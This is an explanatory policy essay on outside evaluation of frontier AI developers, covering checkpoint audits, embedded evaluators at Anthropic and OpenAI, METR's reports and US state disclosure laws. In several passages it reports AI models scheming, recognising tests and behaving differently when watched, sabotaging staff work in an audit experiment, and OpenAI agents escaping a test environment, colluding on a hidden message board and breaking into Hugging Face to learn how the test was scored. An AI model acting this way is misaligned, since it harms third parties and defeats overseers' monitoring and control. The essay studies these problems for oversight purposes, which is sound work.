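Most outside tests examine a model shortly before release, when training is nearly complete. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. A finished model could escape detection if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure to follow. Auditors could also look for scheming in *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, because the model might have been clumsier or reasoned more openly at earlier stages.

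Checkpoint tests can't show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour. To find out, auditors need the training data and records of what the model did during training. They also need to know how the developer reacted to warning signs. A developer that sees alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after many of them the model may have learned to write reassuring reasoning without changing its behaviour.

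Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training, but calls itself "very uncertain" about this. It also intends to carry out such assessments, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. The argument for keeping checkpoints and records is good even if the chance that Apollo is right is modest, since nobody can recover the evidence once the developer has deleted it.

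Some risks arise before release because developers use their newest models in their own work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that these models may have access to sensitive systems and fewer safeguards than public models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check on the version customers receive would have come too late to prevent this.

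Such a check might also miss behaviour that appears only inside the company. To test its audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its staff's work, for example by deleting data. The models generally did not do this in other settings, so an outsider testing them as an ordinary customer would probably have noticed nothing.

Developers may also change a model after auditors have tested it. The AI Security Institute suggests testing at intervals, including when a model in training outperforms the previous best model and when a released model gains new tools, such as web search.

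### When a model recognises a test

Cen and Alur's 2024 claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice no longer holds for models that can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Hobbhahn reported in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that the rate of test awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models.

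A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it behave better. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

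Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, that safe models always pass, and that unsafe models pass 10% of the time when they don't recognise the test. If they never recognise it, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 1%. If they recognise half of the tests and always pass those, a pass lowers it only to about 6%. If they recognise and pass every test, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests of the same kind the auditor runs.

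Reading the chain of thought catches a model's awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down. Anthropic found signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5% in its Mythos Preview model's activations and 0.8% in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations and to any tools that developers use to suppress awareness during their own tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, likewise says outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing. This access would help, but probes for awareness could fail on unfamiliar cases, as the lie detectors did.

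### From finding a fault to fixing it

An audit leads to a repair only if the auditor finds the fault and someone fixes it. Suppose the developer fixes a quarter of the faults that auditors report. If deeper access raises the chance of finding a fault from 40% to 80%, the chance of a repair rises from 10% to 20%. If the developer fixes none of the reported faults, the chance of a repair is zero at any level of access.

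Defenders of deeper access can reply that it also makes findings harder to dismiss. A developer may call one bad answer a fluke, but this is harder if the auditor has traced the answer to a particular part of the model and found an internal report that warned of it. Casper and colleagues add that a precise diagnosis makes a fault easier to repair, and that weak audits can do harm by creating false confidence in a system.

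The reply is a good reason to give auditors more access, since better evidence could raise both chances in the calculation. But any pressure on the developer still has to come from the people who read the findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish a follow-up report after an assessment, stating which recommendations they will adopt. The public could then criticize a developer for refusing a recommendation, but the developer would still be free to refuse.

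## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators desks in their offices and access to unreleased models. An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Unlike auditors who only test the finished model, embedded evaluators can watch models being trained, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

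The arrangements, which grew out of a year of experiments mostly by the nonprofit METR, gave evaluators much more information than before. Whether they also gave evaluators any power over the developer depends on the contracts, which vary considerably.

### METR's early work with developers

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and *agents* are models that carry out tasks on their own. The staff member found several new weaknesses and gave Anthropic a 26-page report. Anthropic soon fixed some of the weaknesses. METR said none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

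In this case, an outsider's findings led to fixes. But an Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and a company that invites someone to look for security flaws presumably wants to fix them. The fixes are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a finding it would rather ignore.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's *risk reports*, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In a review published that May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. It criticized the small sample, coarse questions and framing of Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

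METR published this review along with a second one on the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR (2026) had done the same in March with the report on sabotage. Outside review seems to have improved a document in both cases, but it came too late to affect the release of the model, which customers were already using.

After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR said it had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. METR staff have also tried to correct the impression that the organisation officially oversees the leading companies and would warn the public of anything alarming.

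In the spring of 2026, METR carried out a broader assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

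METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, some of which had required METR to submit reports for approval.

However, METR also allowed any of the companies to leave without explanation at any point before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known. In a hypothetical example, if one company in five had a serious problem, and half of those companies left while all the others stayed, only one in nine of the remaining companies would have a serious problem. A reader who didn't know that any had left would think the industry was safer than it is.

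METR attributed the silent exit to its need for good working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stood by its conclusions, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the September pledges

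In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many agents when some of them broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

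The investigators could explain the incident but arrived too late to prevent it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether monitors cover every use of the model. An outsider can check these procedures only from inside the company.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, whatever its competitors did. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

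Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor to test finished models.

The two developers began to provide details that month. OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a delay with no time limit would work much like a veto on publication.

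Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. A month later, it wrote that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture can avoid financial dependence on Anthropic will depend on how much of its evaluation business comes from Anthropic.

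### What the contracts allow

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. The six evaluators had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

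OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, agreed only in preliminary form, will test OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

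Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not much of an outside check.

The table compares four arrangements. METR appears twice because it began a study of Anthropic's research two months before the company announced the October terms.

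| | METR at Anthropic, August–October study | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Size and duration | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six staff, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six staff for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
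| What the developer can redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
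| Conversations with staff | About 15 interviews | Encouraged, as between colleagues | With pre-approved staff | None listed in the announced terms |

Anthropic's October terms are the most favorable to the evaluator. The company gave up any right to block METR's reports. It can still demand the removal of some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model design, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, although OpenAI can ask them to delay.

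Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter arrangement. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The public will therefore see results only for models OpenAI has already released, even though the Hugging Face break-in showed that serious trouble can start before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

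Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. It can also ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Such a list would let readers tell whether an assessor looked for a problem and found none or lacked the access to look.

Transluce will also report how its working conditions compare with AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Common standards like this would make it easier to compare evaluators' contracts, which each organisation now describes in its own way.

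Outside evaluators can do this work without a developer's money, but they need access that only the developer can provide. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study but used free *tokens*, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens.

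### Talking to employees

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the OpenAI pilot. Apollo might need that right because the interview rules bar it from publishing what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo Research could ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could look for the gap in any monitoring records it had access to. If it found nothing, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes. It also lets the company keep an accurate but awkward remark out of a report if no other evidence is available.

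An employee who is not on OpenAI's pre-approved list can't easily confide in the assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if one approaches them, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is likely to deter employees with something serious to report. Evaluators would most want to hear from these employees, because they know about problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

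Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She doubted that anyone would call this employee-level access. Transluce also says its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

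OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, because Apollo Research will see training data, unreleased models and records of past interventions in training, which few outsiders have ever seen, but Altman promised considerably more.

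### METR's report on Anthropic's research

The most substantial result of embedded work so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to check each model properly before the next arrives.

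Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

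METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR estimated that this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate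 the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Together, the central estimates imply that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two, and that AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year.

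The news coverage left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if METR had published how Anthropic was making faster progress, competitors might have copied it, and the report would have contributed to the race it warned about. But outsiders cannot tell whether each redaction served this purpose.

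METR was at least allowed to tell readers what had happened. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Otherwise, METR would have had to present the index as if it were the main basis for its conclusions, and critics could reasonably have dismissed those conclusions by citing the figure of 1.4.

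METR says in this report that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while the October terms limit redactions to narrow categories. The most likely explanation is that METR did the study under an earlier agreement. Even under the new terms, a category such as model design could still cover a lot of what matters in a study of AI research. METR's later reports will show whether the new terms make much difference.

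### Anthropic's public and private estimates

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

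Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR thought that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study, and gave the personal view that the company had already crossed it.

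In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since a central estimate just below two is less than two, but it left out the company's own doubt on the point readers most needed to know about. Testing Anthropic's public models could not have revealed this doubt. METR found it because it could read both versions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's review, but it allowed METR to disclose these estimates, which is how the public learned of the doubt. Embedded evaluation was useful here even though METR could not order Anthropic to do anything, but it depended on Anthropic's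 consent.

The correction also took nearly three months. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months. Anthropic can also disagree with METR's opinion about the threshold, because it applies its own policy.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's essay cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October, likening METR's team to the examiners who work permanently at the largest banks. Their daily work is similar, since both kinds of evaluator sit among the staff, read internal documents and get to know the institution over time.

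Outside evaluators at AI companies and bank examiners have very different legal positions. Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Under section 1818, regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, impose fines, remove executives and ask a federal court to enforce their orders.

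| | US bank examiners and their agencies | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Statute | Anthropic's agreement |
| If someone refuses to answer | Can compel testimony under oath | Can report the refusal |
| If the practice is dangerous | Can order the bank to stop | Can publish an assessment |
| Who can end the arrangement | Congress, by changing the law | Anthropic |

National banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees. This suggests that an evaluator's independence depends less on who pays it than on whether the payer can withhold the money. If a law required AI developers to pay into a common fund, evaluators could be paid from it without needing to please any particular company.

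METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner. It can publish its overall conclusions, although Anthropic may remove some of the evidence. US regulators generally keep examination reports confidential, and banks are not allowed to publish their own, partly because news of a weakness could start a run. The public usually learns of a problem only if the regulator issues a formal order or the bank fails. Bank examinations can work without publicity because the regulator can act on the findings, while METR has to rely on other people to act.

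Legal powers are also of little use if regulators are slow to use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the authority to force changes, but did not do so in time.

### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges thinks that if Amodei meant that METR could check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, something went badly wrong in the policy or in how Amodei explained it.

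Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Under the stricter rules for financial auditors, an accountant who had lived with or dated people at the audited company would normally have to step aside. Gyges doubts that METR could meet this standard.

These ties could make METR's staff reluctant to embarrass people they know, and METR's account of its spring report shows that concern for relationships affected some of its choices. But METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's public wording on one of the most sensitive questions in the industry. It also disclosed the ties itself. Its record so far is evidence against the charge of capture, though METR might behave differently if a report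 threatened its access.

The objection that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. The contracts give them the right to inspect and publish, and Anthropic's promise not to veto a report is valuable. But no evaluator can require a developer to delay a release, retrain a model or restore a monitor. Access is also voluntary. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for letting assessors in when nobody was forcing it to. A developer that dislikes one report can give the evaluator less access for the next.

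Defenders of embedded evaluation can reply that a developer would now damage its reputation by withdrawing. The four companies in METR's spring study could have left without anyone noticing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since publicly named their evaluators, so reporters would ask questions if METR's team suddenly left. The threat of bad publicity is a sanction of a sort, but it works only while the developer needs outsiders' goodwill.

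The other reply is that evaluators' findings do lead to fixes. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses METR found in the company's monitoring, and METR's criticism appears to have prompted changes to Anthropic's risk reports. Both fixes were cheap and fit the company's own aims. A recommendation to postpone a profitable model would test METR's influence much better, but no such case has yet become public.

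Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has been in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. If a second team could rerun METR's analysis and get the same answer, Anthropic would find the result harder to dismiss, but that team would currently need Anthropic's permission to try.

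METR's report on Anthropic's research had some effect outside the company. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close AI companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself, and some people called for new regulation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts the redactions as necessary to get it. But he also urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. With a subpoena, Congress could legally demand the material that Anthropic had stopped METR from publishing.

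## Laws that require disclosure

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. A *disclosure law* requires an organisation to publish or report information about its AI systems, whether or not it wants to. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for the companies that build the most powerful models.

The three laws share much of their wording. Each defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its main duties on *large frontier developers*, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

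### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect their models from theft. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

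When the company releases a new model, it has to publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, summarizes the risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to publish a report on models it uses only internally, but it has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of their catastrophic risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

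A developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

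California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report required information, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. For the smallest of these developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but do not face this penalty.

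The penalty for ignoring a framework gives SB 53 more force than a simple duty to publish. If a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model before release, it breaks the law by releasing a model without that testing. But the company can change its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently drop the promise and release an untested model before disclosing the change. KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, had warned that many of them were quietly abandoning safety commitments. Companies can still abandon such commitments under SB 53, though it is harder to do so quietly.

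SB 53 does not allow officials to stop, delay or alter a model, whatever they learn from the disclosures. An official at the Office of Emergency Services who read an alarming incident report could pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 had no such requirement.

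Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later analysis by the same committee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the Attorney General even if the company has broken no law. Other employees must rely mainly on an older statute that protects reports of legal violations, so they have less protection when they report something dangerous but lawful.

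### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a model's part in a weapon of mass destruction or a serious crime. The ban covered both releasing a model to customers and using it within the company, with exceptions for training and testing.

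The bill would have given the state binding control by letting the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to hold back or withdraw a model, and for a fine of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. The bill did not require anyone to approve a model in advance, so the Attorney General would have had to learn of the danger and persuade a judge that it was unreasonable. But the state could have acted before anyone was hurt. It could also have demanded the developer's safety plan with almost nothing blacked out.

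Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection, made in a memorandum, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the release limit, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk and a developer could not be sure how a judge would rule. However, courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and the legislature could have kept the limit and defined it more precisely.

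The amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the RAISE Act's original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains no limit on releasing dangerous models, no general duty to have appropriate safeguards and no provision for injunctions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) had listed the release limit first among the differences between the New York and California bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had preferred the original New York version because it gave people some recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

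| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
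| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Power to stop a release | None | Attorney General could ask a court | None | None |

From January 2027, the amended act bars large developers from building, releasing or running a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the new office's costs. The statement has to identify only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, even though the filing requirement resembles a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office can write rules that require companies to report more, which could make the disclosures more informative over time.

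### Illinois and the duty to hire an auditor

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but requires an annual independent audit, which they do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included audits, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York dropped a similar requirement before the RAISE Act passed.

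The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Anthropic and Accenture have invested jointly in evaluation, which may raise doubts about whether Accenture could serve as Anthropic's auditor.

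An evaluator whose access depends on a contract has no comparable right. A developer in Illinois would break the law by refusing all auditors, but it still chooses the auditor and can require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises without taking notes.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The auditor must describe any violations it finds and may recommend improvements. The company can ignore the recommendations, but the Attorney General could use the findings to sue. Without an audit, the state might never discover that a company had broken its framework.

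Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act also lets it redact the copy that officials may request. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to have them. The state may need to settle whether officials can get unredacted reports before the first audits begin.

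The value of the audits will also depend on the standard auditors apply. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five audits of software that analyses DNA for criminal trials with the standard they were supposed to meet. The standard was intended to make laboratories restrict their use of the software where it had performed badly. All five audits could pass as compliant, but none set such restrictions. The standard used verbs such as "address" and "consider", which allowed a laboratory to comply with little or no testing.

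### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a frontier model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less damage than that is none of these, even if the developer has plainly lost control of its agents.

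The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test. Goyal and colleagues attribute the lack of a reporting duty to the test exclusion and to the law's focus on death, injury and catastrophe.

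Someone could argue that the exclusion did not apply because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and had not told the agents to attack another company. The state would then have had to show that the agents' secret message board was a form of deception and that the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The greater risk seems easier to establish than the deception.

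The late changes to SB 53 partly caused the gap by limiting certain kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have gone with the original draft. New York's amended act and SB 315 use the same four definitions as SB 53, so a similar break-in could go unreported in all three states.

The RAISE Act as first passed would probably have covered it. The act's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report it. At the federal level, Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* proposes to count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is injured.

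A wider definition would not have prevented the attack, because a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. But a report would have given the facts to officials who did not need OpenAI's permission to ask for them. Instead, the public had to rely on the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues note that the three investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not question the main model involved.

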